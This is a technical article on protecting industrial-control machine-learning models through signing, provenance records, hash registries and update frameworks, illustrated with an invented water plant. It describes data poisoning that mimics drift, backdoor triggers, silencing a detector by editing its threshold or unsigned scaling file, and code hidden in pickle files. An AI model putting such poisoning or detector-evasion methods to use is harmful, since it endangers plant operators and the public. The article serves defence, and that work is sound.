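# Provenance and Poisoning Controls for AI in Industrial Control Systems

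## What is being protected, and where can it be altered?

Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or change physical processes. The main kind is the industrial control system, which runs waterworks, refineries, power stations and factory lines. Engineers have used statistical models in such plants for many years. They now also use machine-learning models to detect attacks, predict equipment failures, inspect products and, in some plants, adjust control. The behaviour of these models comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

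An attacker who can manipulate the data a model learns from can also manipulate the model's logic, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies. Provenance controls check where data and models came from and whether anyone has altered them since. Poisoning controls look for data that someone falsified to mislead a model, including data that was already false at the first check. How much either type of control can achieve depends on the route the data takes from the instrument that produces a reading to the model that learns from it.

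### The layers of a plant

Industrial control works in loops. A sensor measures a physical property such as water level, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a response, and an actuator, such as a valve or pump motor, carries it out. Supervisory and lower-level loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a specialised real-time computer close to its sensors and actuators. Above the PLCs, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system polls many controllers at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new targets. Operators watch and adjust the process on screens. A database called the historian stores sensor readings and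 equipment states over time and is the usual source of training data.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into numbered layers using the Purdue model. The table below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies published in December 2025. The table includes both established and potential uses of AI.

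| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units (controllers at outlying sites) | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems (which run a single site), operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
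| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance from historian data; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents for workflow; combined analysis of OT and office data, including threat detection |

Most models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive. Large language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The level is a rough guide to how fast a bad model can do damage. At level 3, an engineer can question a maintenance recommendation before anyone acts on it. A model inside a PLC is next to the actuators, and CISA urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

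### An invented water plant

The plant and numbers in this example are invented. A town stores treated water in a tank, where the water is normally between 2 and 4 metres deep. A level sensor reports the depth to a PLC, which starts the inlet pump when the level drops and stops it when the tank is nearly full. A flow meter sits on the inlet pipe. The SCADA system polls the PLC every 5 seconds, and the historian stores the results.

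An outside vendor supplies an anomaly detector, which runs on a server at level 3 and watches the readings for signs of attack. Every week the plant exports the latest historian data, and the vendor retrains the detector on it and sends back four files:

- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training;
- a scaling file, which converts raw readings into the range the model expects;
- a settings file, which holds the alarm threshold;
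- the program that runs the model.

Weekly retraining is a response to drift, the change in process data over time from ordinary causes such as wear, seasons or new equipment. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites an earlier study of two public datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The process had drifted so far between the two recordings that a detector trained on the old data was useless on the new. Retraining on new data solved that problem, but regular retraining also gives anyone who can influence the new data a recurring opportunity to influence the detector.

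The detectors that Kravchik and his co-authors examined are autoencoders, neural networks that compress a short sequence of readings and then reconstruct it. After training on normal operation, the network reconstructs normal sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly. At each moment *t* the detector takes the largest gap between any reconstructed signal and the matching real one:

r(t) = max over signals i of |ŷᵢ(t) − yᵢ(t)|

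Here yᵢ is the real value of signal i and ŷᵢ is the reconstructed value. The detector raises an alarm only if r stays above a threshold τ throughout a window of length W, so a single spike does not trigger it.

The rule also depends on the vendor's smaller files. The weights determine ŷ, but τ and W are in the settings file. Anyone who raises τ far enough silences the detector without changing the weights. Pairing last month's scaling file with this week's weights could also make the detector unreliable, even though both files are genuine.

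### Where the data can change

At the sensor, an attacker can swap the device, reprogram it, influence it from outside or send false values over the cable or radio link. Kravchik and colleagues assume this kind of access in their threat model, where the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. Suppose the level sensor in the invented plant reports a low tank while the tank is full. The PLC keeps the pump running, the tank overflows, and the historian stores a low level. Redundant sensors help with faults but much less against a deliberate attack, since sensors of the same kind tend to share a location, physical protection and often a supplier. The flow meter may be more useful here, because it measures a different quantity and its readings have to be consistent with the level sensor's.

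The PLC is the other usual entry point, where an attacker can corrupt both the data it reports upward and the commands it sends to the actuators. Kravchik and his co-authors think it is more realistic to assume that an attacker can reach only the sensors when the sensors are spread over a large area and the PLC is in a guarded room. They argue from plant layout and cite no incident counts, and their argument would carry less weight for a compact plant behind one fence.

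Devices exchange data in network messages, and many plants still use protocols that don't check who sent a message or whether it changed on the way. In February 2026, as MeriTalk reported, CISA warned that attackers on such a network can impersonate a device or modify a message in transit. The historian can therefore receive a false reading even when the sensor sent a correct one.

Anyone with write access to the historian can edit, delete or backfill records long after the event. The recorded series can also jump for innocent reasons, such as when someone replaces a sensor that reports in metres with one that reports in feet. NSA cites a change of units in the upstream data as one cause of drift. CISA tells operators to manage who can view, access or modify their OT data, and to find out how vendors reach it.

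The export creates another copy of the data. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out and the vendor has no standing connection inward, with one-way transfer and audited staging areas where data must cross into business networks. This protects the plant from problems on the vendor's side. It doesn't protect the data after it leaves the plant, and someone could edit a file in the staging area.

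Labelling is easy to overlook because it can go wrong even when every reading is intact. For an anomaly detector, labelling mostly means deciding which stretches of data count as normal. In the setting that Kravchik and colleagues study, the detector is retrained only on data that triggered no alert, so any anomaly it misses is treated as normal when the next version is trained.

During training, the vendor holds both the data and the model. Anyone with access to the vendor's systems can change the data after the plant's last check on it, alter the training program, or edit the finished weights. The plant sees only the data it sent and the files it got back. Someone could also replace any of the four files on the way to the plant or, later, on the server.

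*Data poisoning* is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the resulting model behaves. An attacker can do it at any point from the sensor to the training run. A *backdoor* is hidden model behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a detector with a backdoor might catch every test attack except those that coincide with one odd pattern in the flow meter readings. Poisoning the training data is one way to plant a backdoor, and editing the model's weights directly is another.

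Telling poisoning from drift is harder than the definitions suggest. NSA's rule of thumb, that gradual change more likely means drift and abrupt, dramatic change more likely means an attack, is weak and possibly backwards for a detector that is retrained on a schedule. In the attack that Kravchik and his co-authors describe, data that triggers an alert never reaches the training set, so the attacker has to move the readings gradually, which looks like wear. An abrupt jump may come from a harmless change of units, such as a new sensor that reports in feet.

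### Four claims about a file

A *digest* is the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function run on a file. Changing one reading in a week of historian data from 2.41 to 2.42 gives a completely different digest. The plant can compute a digest at export and the vendor can compute it again on receipt. A match shows that the file has not changed since export, but only if the vendor can trust the digest it received from the plant. If the plant sent the digest in the same folder as the file, an attacker could have replaced both.

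A *digital signature* addresses that weakness. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact content. A *manifest* lists files and their digests. A *signed manifest* adds a signature over that list, so the plant can check all four of the vendor's files, and the signer, in one step. *Provenance* is the record of where an artifact came from and what was done to it. NSA recommends keeping that record in a signed, append-only ledger so that no single party can rewrite it unnoticed.

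People often run together four separate claims about a file, and these tools can support only the first three:

1. The file is unchanged.
2. The named party signed it.
3. Its history is on record.
4. Its content is true.

Suppose somebody tampered with the water plant's level sensor on Thursday night, so that it reported 2.1 metres when the tank stood at 4. On Friday the plant exports the week's data, computes the digest and signs it. The vendor's copy matches the digest, so the file hasn't changed since the digest was computed. The signature verifies, so the plant's key signed it, though a thief with a copy of the key could have produced an equally valid signature. The provenance record correctly names the sensor, the historian and the export job. All three claims are true, but the file still contains the false reading because the tampering happened before the plant computed the digest.

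The first three claims concern the file and the people who handled it, but the fourth concerns the tank, so no computation on the file alone can settle it. That takes other evidence, such as flow meter readings, the pump's running hours or a report from an operator who looked. NSA quotes a similar caution about media files, that signed provenance metadata gives context but "does not allow a consumer to determine whether a piece of content is ‘true’".

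Official vocabulary does not help distinguish the claims. The same guidance uses a definition of data integrity, borrowed from the US intelligence community, that covers trust in data "due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and, for data in movement, the absence of unexpected change. A supplier who promises "integrity" could mean the first claim or the third, and a buyer may well take it to mean the fourth.

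A digest mismatch can also result from a broken transfer, or from an engineer correcting a mistake and forgetting to sign the new version, so it does not prove an attack.

### Why office practice does not carry over

Office IT departments have used digests and signatures for decades, and most of the mathematics works unchanged in a plant, but the equipment makes them harder to use. NIST says typical IT components last three to five years and OT components last 10 to 15, sometimes longer. A PLC of that age may have no spare memory or computing power for encryption or logging, and there may be no way to add any. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a purchasing guide for plant operators, lists weak authentication, limited logging and insecure legacy protocols among the common weaknesses of OT products. Limited logging weakens provenance because nobody can trace a reading through a device that kept no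 record of it.

Secure versions of the common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises CISA's interviews with operators in five sectors, including water, about why so few use them. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Operators also feared that an expired certificate, the credential that ties a key to its owner, could cause a device to drop a critical safety message. Some plants put a gateway in front of old equipment to authenticate its traffic, but this protects only the part of the connection the gateway covers. If the invented plant did this, the gateway would sign whatever data it received, and that data could still be altered on the cable from sensor to PLC.

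Model files are easier to protect than live readings partly because the plant has enough time to check them. One industrial standard allows certain protection messages at most 3 milliseconds from end to end, and operators worried that signing them on a slow device would exceed that limit. A package of model files that arrives once a week has no comparable deadline.

OT networks used to be isolated from other networks. That separation has eroded, but NIST still recommends barriers between plant and office networks, including gateways that pass data in only one direction. These barriers keep attackers out, but they also prevent a server at level 3 from going online to check whether a vendor's key is still valid.

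Weekly retraining is hard to fit into the way plants manage change. Operators often plan outages days or weeks ahead, and NIST expects both the vendor and the user to test software updates thoroughly before installation. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on artificial intelligence and machine learning for the next revision of the guide.

Office networks and plants differ most in what happens when a check fails. On an office network, refusing a suspicious file usually causes a delay. In a plant, a wrong model can hide an overflow or raise false alarms that lead to needless shutdowns. A missing model can also do harm, particularly at level 1, where it may be helping to hold the process in a safe state. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." CISA accordingly wants every process that relies on AI to have a fallback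 to conventional automation or manual operation. The invented plant can easily fall back by rejecting this week's files and keeping last week's detector, but this works only for a week or two, until drift starts to make the old detector unreliable.

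## What does a signed model manifest prove?

Every week, the invented water plant has to check whether the four files it received are the ones its vendor made. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for doing this, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature file that covers a set of related files, such as weights, configuration files and datasets.

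Sigstore, an open-source signing project, hosts a free command-line tool for the format. The latest release on record is Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), dated 10 October 2025, which the project still classes as alpha software. The signed statement inside each signature file has its own version number, 1.0. In July 2026, project lead Mihai Maruseac said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that version 1.2 of the tool was due soon and that version 2 would change the signature file.

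### From four files to one signature

Suppose the vendor puts the week's four files in one folder and runs the tool on it.

1. The tool computes a digest of each file. It can hash a very large file in pieces, so that several processors share the work.
2. It writes the manifest, which pairs each digest with its file's path.
3. It puts the list into a standard layout for claims about software, called an in-toto statement.
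4. It signs the statement with the vendor's private key and places the statement and signature together in an envelope.
5. It adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves the result as one extra file. The model's own files stay as they were.

The outermost layer is called a Sigstore bundle, but the tool produces it even when the vendor signs with an ordinary key and never contacts Sigstore.

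In symbols, if H is the hash function and the files f₁ to f₄ sit at the paths p₁ to p₄, the manifest is

M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), (p₂, H(f₂)), (p₃, H(f₃)), (p₄, H(f₄))}

and the signature s is Sign(k, M), where k is the vendor's private key. The plant first checks s against M with the matching public key. It then hashes the files on its own disk to build a second list, M′, and accepts the package only if M′ = M. The signature has to come first, because until it verifies, the plant has no reason to believe the digests in M.

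If the vendor signed each file separately, people could mix signed files that were never meant to work together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. For example, last month's scaling file and this week's weights would each have a valid signature. With one signature over the whole list, the old scaling file fails the check. A complete package from last month still passes, so the plant needs another way to tell which version is current.

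### Checking the water plant's package

The table shows what the plant learns in five cases. The vendor signed the package correctly in all of them. Something went wrong after signing in every case except the fourth, where something was already missing from the list when the vendor signed it.

| What happened | Signature on the list | Files compared with the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the weights | Valid | One digest differs | Fails |
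| Someone added a fifth file | Valid | One file is not on the list | Fails by default |
| Someone swapped in last month's scaling file | Valid | One digest differs | Fails |
| Someone altered a scaling file that the vendor had left off the list | Valid | Every listed file matches | Passes |
| An intruder replaced all four files and signed a new list | Not valid for the vendor's key | Would match, but the check has already failed | Fails |

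A failed check does not always show what went wrong. In Red Hat's worked example, someone signs IBM's Granite language model, deletes its configuration file and runs the check again. The tool prints "Signature mismatch", although the signature is fine and the problem is the missing file. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added detail about the cause of a failure. That helps a plant engineer distinguish an interrupted download from an edited threshold.

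The added file makes the check fail by default, but version 1.1.0 also introduced an option to ignore unlisted files. An engineer might well turn it on if the detector writes logs into its own folder, because every check after the first would otherwise fail. But a program may load any file in its folder, so an ignored file could be harmful. Moving the logs elsewhere is the better fix.

The unlisted scaling file is the most worrying case in the table, because the plant's check reports no problem. The vendor could easily have a sensible reason for leaving it out, such as the plant's engineers adjusting the scaling whenever they replace a sensor, and so keep it in another folder and sign only the rest. Anyone who can edit the file can make a nearly full tank look normal to the detector without changing the model's weights. The vendor can also tell the tool to skip a file while signing. Since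 version 1.1.0, the signature records the skipped files, and the plant's copy of the tool can skip them automatically too. The plant therefore needs to read both the list of files and the list of exclusions to know what the signature covers.

This gap is common outside industry. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack that works through the templates and settings around a model while the weights stay intact. It reports that deployments often sign only the weights or the packaged program, which leaves the templates and settings open to change. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack "by construction", but open model hubs rarely do this.

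The intruder's package in the last row is internally consistent. It fails verification only because the plant supplies the vendor's public key or expected identity from its own records. Sigstore's instructions require users to configure this key or identity themselves because there is no sensible default. A home-made script that took the public key from the bundle it was checking would accept the forgery.

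Version 1.0 of the tool had a serious bug. Its command-line program could find a bad signature and still report success, both in its printed message and in its exit code. A plant script that used that exit code to decide whether to install a model would have installed an altered one. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, but it is still a good reason to test the check with a deliberately damaged package before relying on it.

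A model can also be checked too early. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that recipients verify a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check matters in a plant, where a server may restart and reload the detector days after delivery. Few systems run these checks automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how data centres deliver models to their servers, finds that publishers sign their models but that checking on the download path remains manual.

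### Whose key does the plant rely on?

OMS allows several kinds of signing key, and the choice decides whom the plant has to trust.

With a long-lived key, the vendor creates one key pair and gives the plant the public half, perhaps on a visit to install the detector. This requires no outside service, so it suits an isolated network. However, anyone who copies the private key can sign as the vendor until the plant learns of the theft and stops accepting that key. Version 1.1.0 lets the vendor keep the key inside a hardware device, such as a USB security key, which makes it much harder to copy. The most serious limit of hardware protection in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), a report on a scheme that ties encrypted models to particular machines, is that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is in authorised hands or an attacker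 has extracted it from the chip.

A certificate adds a third party, a certificate authority, which vouches that a key belongs to a named company. Once the plant stores the authority's root certificate, the vendor can change its key without sending anyone to the site. The example command that Maruseac and colleagues publish for this method specifies a root certificate but no signer. A plant that used a large public authority as its root might therefore accept packages from that authority's other customers, so a root that issues certificates only to the vendor would be safer. No outside authority vouches for a self-signed certificate, so it gives the plant little more than a key with a name attached.

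Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works. The vendor's training job, or an employee, proves its identity to a login provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues that identity a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that is meant only to grow. The vendor ships the model with proof that its entry is in the log. That proof lets the plant verify the signature after the certificate has expired, even offline if it has the right material on site.

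The expected identity can be a person's account or an automated job. A plant that accepts only the vendor's training job as the signer would reject a model that an employee signed by hand.

Sigstore's log makes it visible when a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it. Sigstore claims that the log prevents such releases, but an insider with access to the right account can still produce a valid signature, and the entry sits in the log until someone notices it. Sigstore tells signers to watch the log for their own identity. The log is also reliable only if its operator is honest. When Sigstore first released the second version of its log software, it listed a stronger guarantee against rewriting, built on outside witnesses, as still "to be implemented".

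| Method | What the plant keeps on record | Whom the plant must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The vendor's public key | The person who delivered that key, and the vendor to guard the private one for years |
| Certificate | A root certificate | The authority to issue certificates only to the right company, and the vendor to guard its current key |
| Sigstore | The vendor's expected identity and login provider, plus Sigstore's own public keys | The login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and log operator, and the vendor to protect its account and watch the log |

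The project recommends Sigstore because signers no longer have to store keys or revoke leaked ones. Maruseac conceded on the podcast that Sigstore is far from universally adopted, which is why the format also supports the older methods. A small vendor that supplies only one plant may find a key in a hardware device more practical. An organisation can also run a private copy of Sigstore, but it then has to run the certificate authority and the log itself.

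### Does signing prevent poisoned models?

Red Hat lists protection against "model or dataset poisoning" among the purposes of signing, which is true when the poisoning happens after signing. The check fails if someone swaps the vendor's signed detector for a poisoned one or edits a signed dataset in transit. CoSAI states the guarantee more carefully, saying that nobody tampered with the files between when the producer signed them and when the recipient checked them.

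The signature does not cover anything that went wrong before signing. If the vendor trains in good faith on the week with the tampered level sensor, it will sign a detector that may have learned to treat an overflow as normal. In an earlier post on AI supply chains, Google listed a compromised training process among the attacks that model signing does not cover, and proposed addressing them with signed records of how a model was made. Those records are a separate tool and have their own gaps.

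The earlier a vendor signs a model, the more of its own work the guarantee covers. CoSAI wants producers to sign as early as possible because a malicious insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. Maruseac mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model, so that training resumed from a damaged version. A signature on the finished model would still have been valid.

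However early the vendor signs, a dishonest vendor can still sign a model with a backdoor, and a thief with the vendor's key can sign anything. A valid signature also does not show that the detector works. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness, which depend on the training process and the data.

Signing does not, in general, prevent poisoned models. Its defenders have a better argument, that signing makes somebody answerable. CoSAI bases its whole scheme on this. A producer makes a signed claim, the recipient decides whether to trust that producer, and a producer caught in a false claim loses trust. On public hubs, the name on a model's page is not enough to establish who produced it. Maruseac described several uploaders of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They included Meta itself and security researchers who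 had uploaded malicious versions to demonstrate the problem. A signature would not make those versions safe, but it would stop anyone from passing them off as Meta's.

Signing also narrows the search after an incident. Suppose the town's tank overflows and the detector stays silent. An engineer hashes the files on the server and compares them with the signed list. If they differ, someone changed a file after the vendor signed it, and investigators can examine the delivery route and the server. If they match, investigators can turn to the vendor's training run, its training data and the readings from that night. The comparison is not conclusive. An intruder might have restored the original files, so the plant also needs a record of the checks it made at the time. If a thief signed the model with the vendor's key, a match will wrongly implicate the vendor. The vendor may be able to show from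 a transparency log that the signing matched none of its releases, but signing with a long-lived key creates no such log unless the vendor keeps one.

A producer can use a signature to show that a harmful file was not the one it released, but if it did release that file, the signature is evidence against the producer. CoSAI therefore takes the argument from accountability too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures".

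### Code inside a signed file

Many weights files contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, stores each object as a small program that rebuilds it, and loading the file runs that program. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that whoever controls those instructions can run any code on the machine that loads the file. In a plant, that machine is the level 3 server with a view of the whole process, and the damage would come before the detector scored any readings.

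A signature doesn't protect the plant from malicious code that was already in the file when the vendor signed it. The file will pass verification, and the plant will load it and run the code. The signature does reduce the number of people who could have put the code there, because a file altered after signing will fail the check. This protection works only if the plant checks the file before loading it.

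*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several formats besides pickle in which an attacker can hide code that runs when the file is loaded, including joblib, HDF5 and files saved with the standard function of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The plant should ask about the scaling file too, because an engineer can save a fitted scaler with pickle or joblib as easily as a model.

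There are two main ways to restrict a weights file to weights. One is to use a format such as safetensors, which stores arrays of numbers with a short description and has no place for instructions. The other is PyTorch's weights-only loader, which reads pickle files but rejects any that call functions outside an approved set. *PickleBall* (2025) surveyed 1,426 model repositories on Hugging Face and found that 219 (15.4%) held at least one pickle model that the weights-only loader would not open. A harmless model for finding names in English text, with over a million downloads, was among those that raised warnings. Users of such models have to rely instead on scanners that look for suspicious instructions.

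The older pickle format is still in use. *PickleFuzzer* cites a count showing that monthly downloads from Hugging Face repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. The water plant is in a stronger position than the users downloading from those repositories because it has one vendor and a contract. It can insist on safetensors for the weights and a plain text format for the scaling and settings, and reject anything else even if it is signed. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of such a local rule.

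Weights-only formats protect only against code that runs when the model is loaded. A safetensors file can still contain poisoned weights. The vendor's fourth file, the program that runs the model, is itself code, so the plant still has to review it or trust whoever wrote it.

### Who signs, and what more they could sign

Among the large publishers, NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature covers delivery from the catalogue to the customer but not the steps between training and release. For example, the page shows a "signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A customer who verifies that copy confirms that it is what NVIDIA published, but not that it matches what Meta trained. NVIDIA's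 instructions also tell customers to download its certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. A plant would do better to save the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and use the saved copy from then on.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under an IBM identity, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break it. Red Hat distributes its own build of the tool as a technology preview, and PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026) lists a release in April 2026. Maruseac said that his group had been working with Kaggle, Google's data science site, to have Kaggle's software sign a model at upload and its servers check the signature. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports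 that many repositories still offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. All of these publishers distribute general-purpose models to the public, so a plant with a specialist vendor will probably have to ask for signing in the contract.

CoSAI wants signatures to cover more than a list of files. Its paper distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to its digests, which is what OMS does now. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim states something about the model, such as its score on a named test. CoSAI arranges these claims in three levels of maturity. The first is basic integrity, the second is chains of signatures that link a model to the models and data it came from, and the third is detailed records that software can check against an organisation's rules. The paper recommends OMS as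 the format, but this recommendation is not independent, because Maruseac was one of the paper's editors.

A property claim could be useful to the water plant. For example, the vendor might sign a statement that this week's detector caught 38 of 40 simulated attacks. Nobody could then alter the score or attach it to a different model unnoticed, but the plant would still have only the vendor's word that the test was fair and the result was real. CoSAI lets other parties add their own signed claims about the same model, so the plant could ask an independent laboratory to run the test and sign the result, or run it on site and sign the result itself.

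A signature file can currently hold only one type of statement, so a model with a long history would arrive with a few files of weights and, by Maruseac's estimate, tens of signature files. Version 2 of the format is meant to put all the statements in a single file. The first proposal was a text document with one signed statement per line, but Maruseac himself pointed out that somebody could delete a line. The remaining lines would still verify, so if the deleted line recorded a failed test, the plant would have no way of knowing that the test had taken place.

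## How can a plant check a model on an isolated network?

A signature stays valid on every package the vendor has signed, including versions it has since replaced. A plant with an internet connection can ask the vendor which version is current and whether the signing key is still good. An isolated plant has to bring that information in with the model or rely on its own records.

Suppose the town installs a second copy of its anomaly detector at a remote pumping station. The copy runs on an edge device, a small industrial computer close to the PLC. The device has no internet connection, so a technician brings each update on a USB drive.

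### From the vendor to the pumping station

The package passes through four checks, and only the first needs a connection.

| Place | What the plant checks | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Staging machine, outside the OT network | Signature, file list and file formats; the vendor's latest version number and its list of revoked keys | Needed for the version number and the revocation list |
| Test system, separate from the live process | Signature again, then the detector's behaviour on recorded data and simulated faults | Not needed |
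| Site hash registry | Whether the digest up for approval is the one the engineers tested | Not needed |
| Edge device | Signature, digest, version number and expiry date | Not needed, but the expiry check needs a reliable clock |

A one-way gateway that sends plant data outward can't carry a model inward, so even a well-separated plant needs another way to bring models in, such as a USB drive. Anyone who handles the drive can change its contents, so the plant checks the model's signature again after each transfer.

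Only testing can show whether the detector works at this plant. CISA advises operators to start on test equipment, where they can run rough trials quickly, and then move to realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached. Virtual controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects don't matter. The town's engineers might replay a month of historian data and a few simulated overflows. They should compute the package's digest on the test system itself, to ensure that the package they approve is the one they tested.

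### The site's own list

A *hash registry* is an operator's list of the digests approved for use at a site. The vendor's signature on version 13 shows that the vendor released it, while the registry entry shows that the town tested that exact version and agreed to run it on a particular device. When version 14 arrives, its signature will also be valid, but the edge device will not run it until someone at the town adds its digest to the registry.

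One digest can represent all four files. CoSAI suggests computing a root hash over the whole manifest so that other documents can refer to a model by a single value. The device has to compute that value from its own files rather than copy it from the manifest.

Plants already use the same idea for programs. NIST defines an application whitelist, now usually called an allowlist, as a list of the applications and components authorised for use in an organisation. Security software blocks everything else. This suits control systems because an operator screen may run the same few programs for years. NCCIC's *Guidelines for Application Whitelisting in Industrial Control Systems*, by specialists from the US Department of Homeland Security and NSA, explains how to build the list. Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Adds ICS Whitelisting Guide to Site* (2016) reported its release that April.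 The software first records which programs run, preferably on a clean reference copy of the system so that existing malware doesn't get onto the list. This learning mode can miss programs that run only in an emergency, so engineers have to add those themselves.

An allowlist can hold the digest of each program, or it can accept anything that a trusted vendor has signed. NCCIC points out that trusting the vendor's signature saves work, because a signed patch needs no new entry. For models, trusting signatures this way would remove the main benefit of a registry, because a device that accepts everything the vendor signed will also accept a faulty version that the vendor has replaced.

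An ordinary allowlist may not check the model, because it checks programs when they start, and the detector's weights and settings are data that an approved program opens. NCCIC describes a related weakness with Java, .NET and scripting languages, where malware can exploit applications that run inside an approved environment. The program that loads the detector therefore has to check the weights and settings against the hash registry.

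The vendor should not be able to add entries, because the registry would then only duplicate the vendor's signature. Requiring one person to test a package and another to approve it prevents an attacker with a single stolen password from adding a model. NCCIC advises alerting all administrators to any change in an allowlist, and the same rule makes sense for a hash registry. The town could sign the registry with its own key, keep that key off the edge device and give each edition a version number. Without version numbers, an attacker could replace the registry with an older edition, whose signature is still genuine, and so restore an approval that the town has withdrawn.

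Some of these controls have worked on industrial equipment in a laboratory. *Protecting Information and System Integrity in Industrial Control System Environments* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2022) describes four example systems built for NIST, two around an assembly-line cell and two around a simulated chemical process. Allowlisting tools blocked a test malware file in all four, and write-protected drives prevented stored files from being changed or deleted. These results concern programs, stored data and controller firmware. They support the individual controls but do not show that a working plant has run the whole chain of controls for an AI model.

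### When an old version comes back

Suppose version 12 of the detector misses slow overflows. The vendor fixes the fault in version 13, which the town installs. An attacker who kept a copy of version 12 puts it on the technician's USB drive. The signature is genuine and every file matches the manifest. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, the project behind an open specification for software updates, calls this a rollback attack.

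A version counter prevents it. The device stores the highest version number it has accepted, c, and installs a package with version number v only if

v > c

Here c is 13 and v is 12, so the device refuses the package. The version number has to be part of the signed material, or the attacker could relabel version 12 as version 14. The device also has to store c where an attacker can't reset it, and check each package's version against it. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a program for The Update Framework that compared new version numbers with zero instead of its stored records in most of its version checks, so those checks always passed. Version 0.3.0 of the program fixed the bug.

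The hash registry also prevents the rollback if the town withdraws version 12 when it approves version 13. Otherwise, version 12 would still pass the hash check.

The counter doesn't help if the device never receives version 13. An attacker who intercepts the new package can keep supplying version 12, which is still the highest version the device has seen. This is a freeze attack, and The Update Framework counters it with expiry dates. The specification divides the job among four signed files:

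| File | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for the other files | Lets the vendor replace stolen or old keys |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file to install | Exposes altered packages |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Prevents rollback and mixtures of old and new |
| Timestamp | The digest of the snapshot file, re-signed frequently | Exposes a freeze, because it soon expires |

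The device checks the version numbers of these signed files, not the number the vendor gives the model. Suppose targets file 40 lists detector version 12 and targets file 41 lists detector version 13. Once the device has accepted file 41, it rejects file 40 if an attacker resends it. If detector version 13 turns out to be worse, the vendor can sign targets file 42, which lists version 12 again.

Deliberately returning to an old version therefore requires a new signature. In *Ability to Downgrade with Offline Updates*, a support thread on the forum of the industrial computer maker Toradex, a customer inserted the memory card with the previous version, but the update program rejected it. The advice was to create a new offline package containing the old version. The town should arrange this with its vendor in advance, because its own engineers can't sign such a package at short notice.

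An attacker with access to the signing process could also abuse the counter by publishing a very large version number, so that every later update looks old. Under The Update Framework, the device can recover because it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files and restarts the count when the root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys.

### Clocks and revocation lists

The Update Framework expects devices to fetch a new timestamp file often, which the pumping station cannot do. In *Offline Updates*, Oster and Wise (2021) propose an alternative for Uptane, a related system designed for cars and now also used in other devices. They name industrial automation on fully isolated networks as one use. The technician's drive carries the update files, the signed lists that authorise them, and every root file from the first to the latest. The device checks signatures, version numbers and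 expiry dates, and stops if the list offers more than one file it could install.

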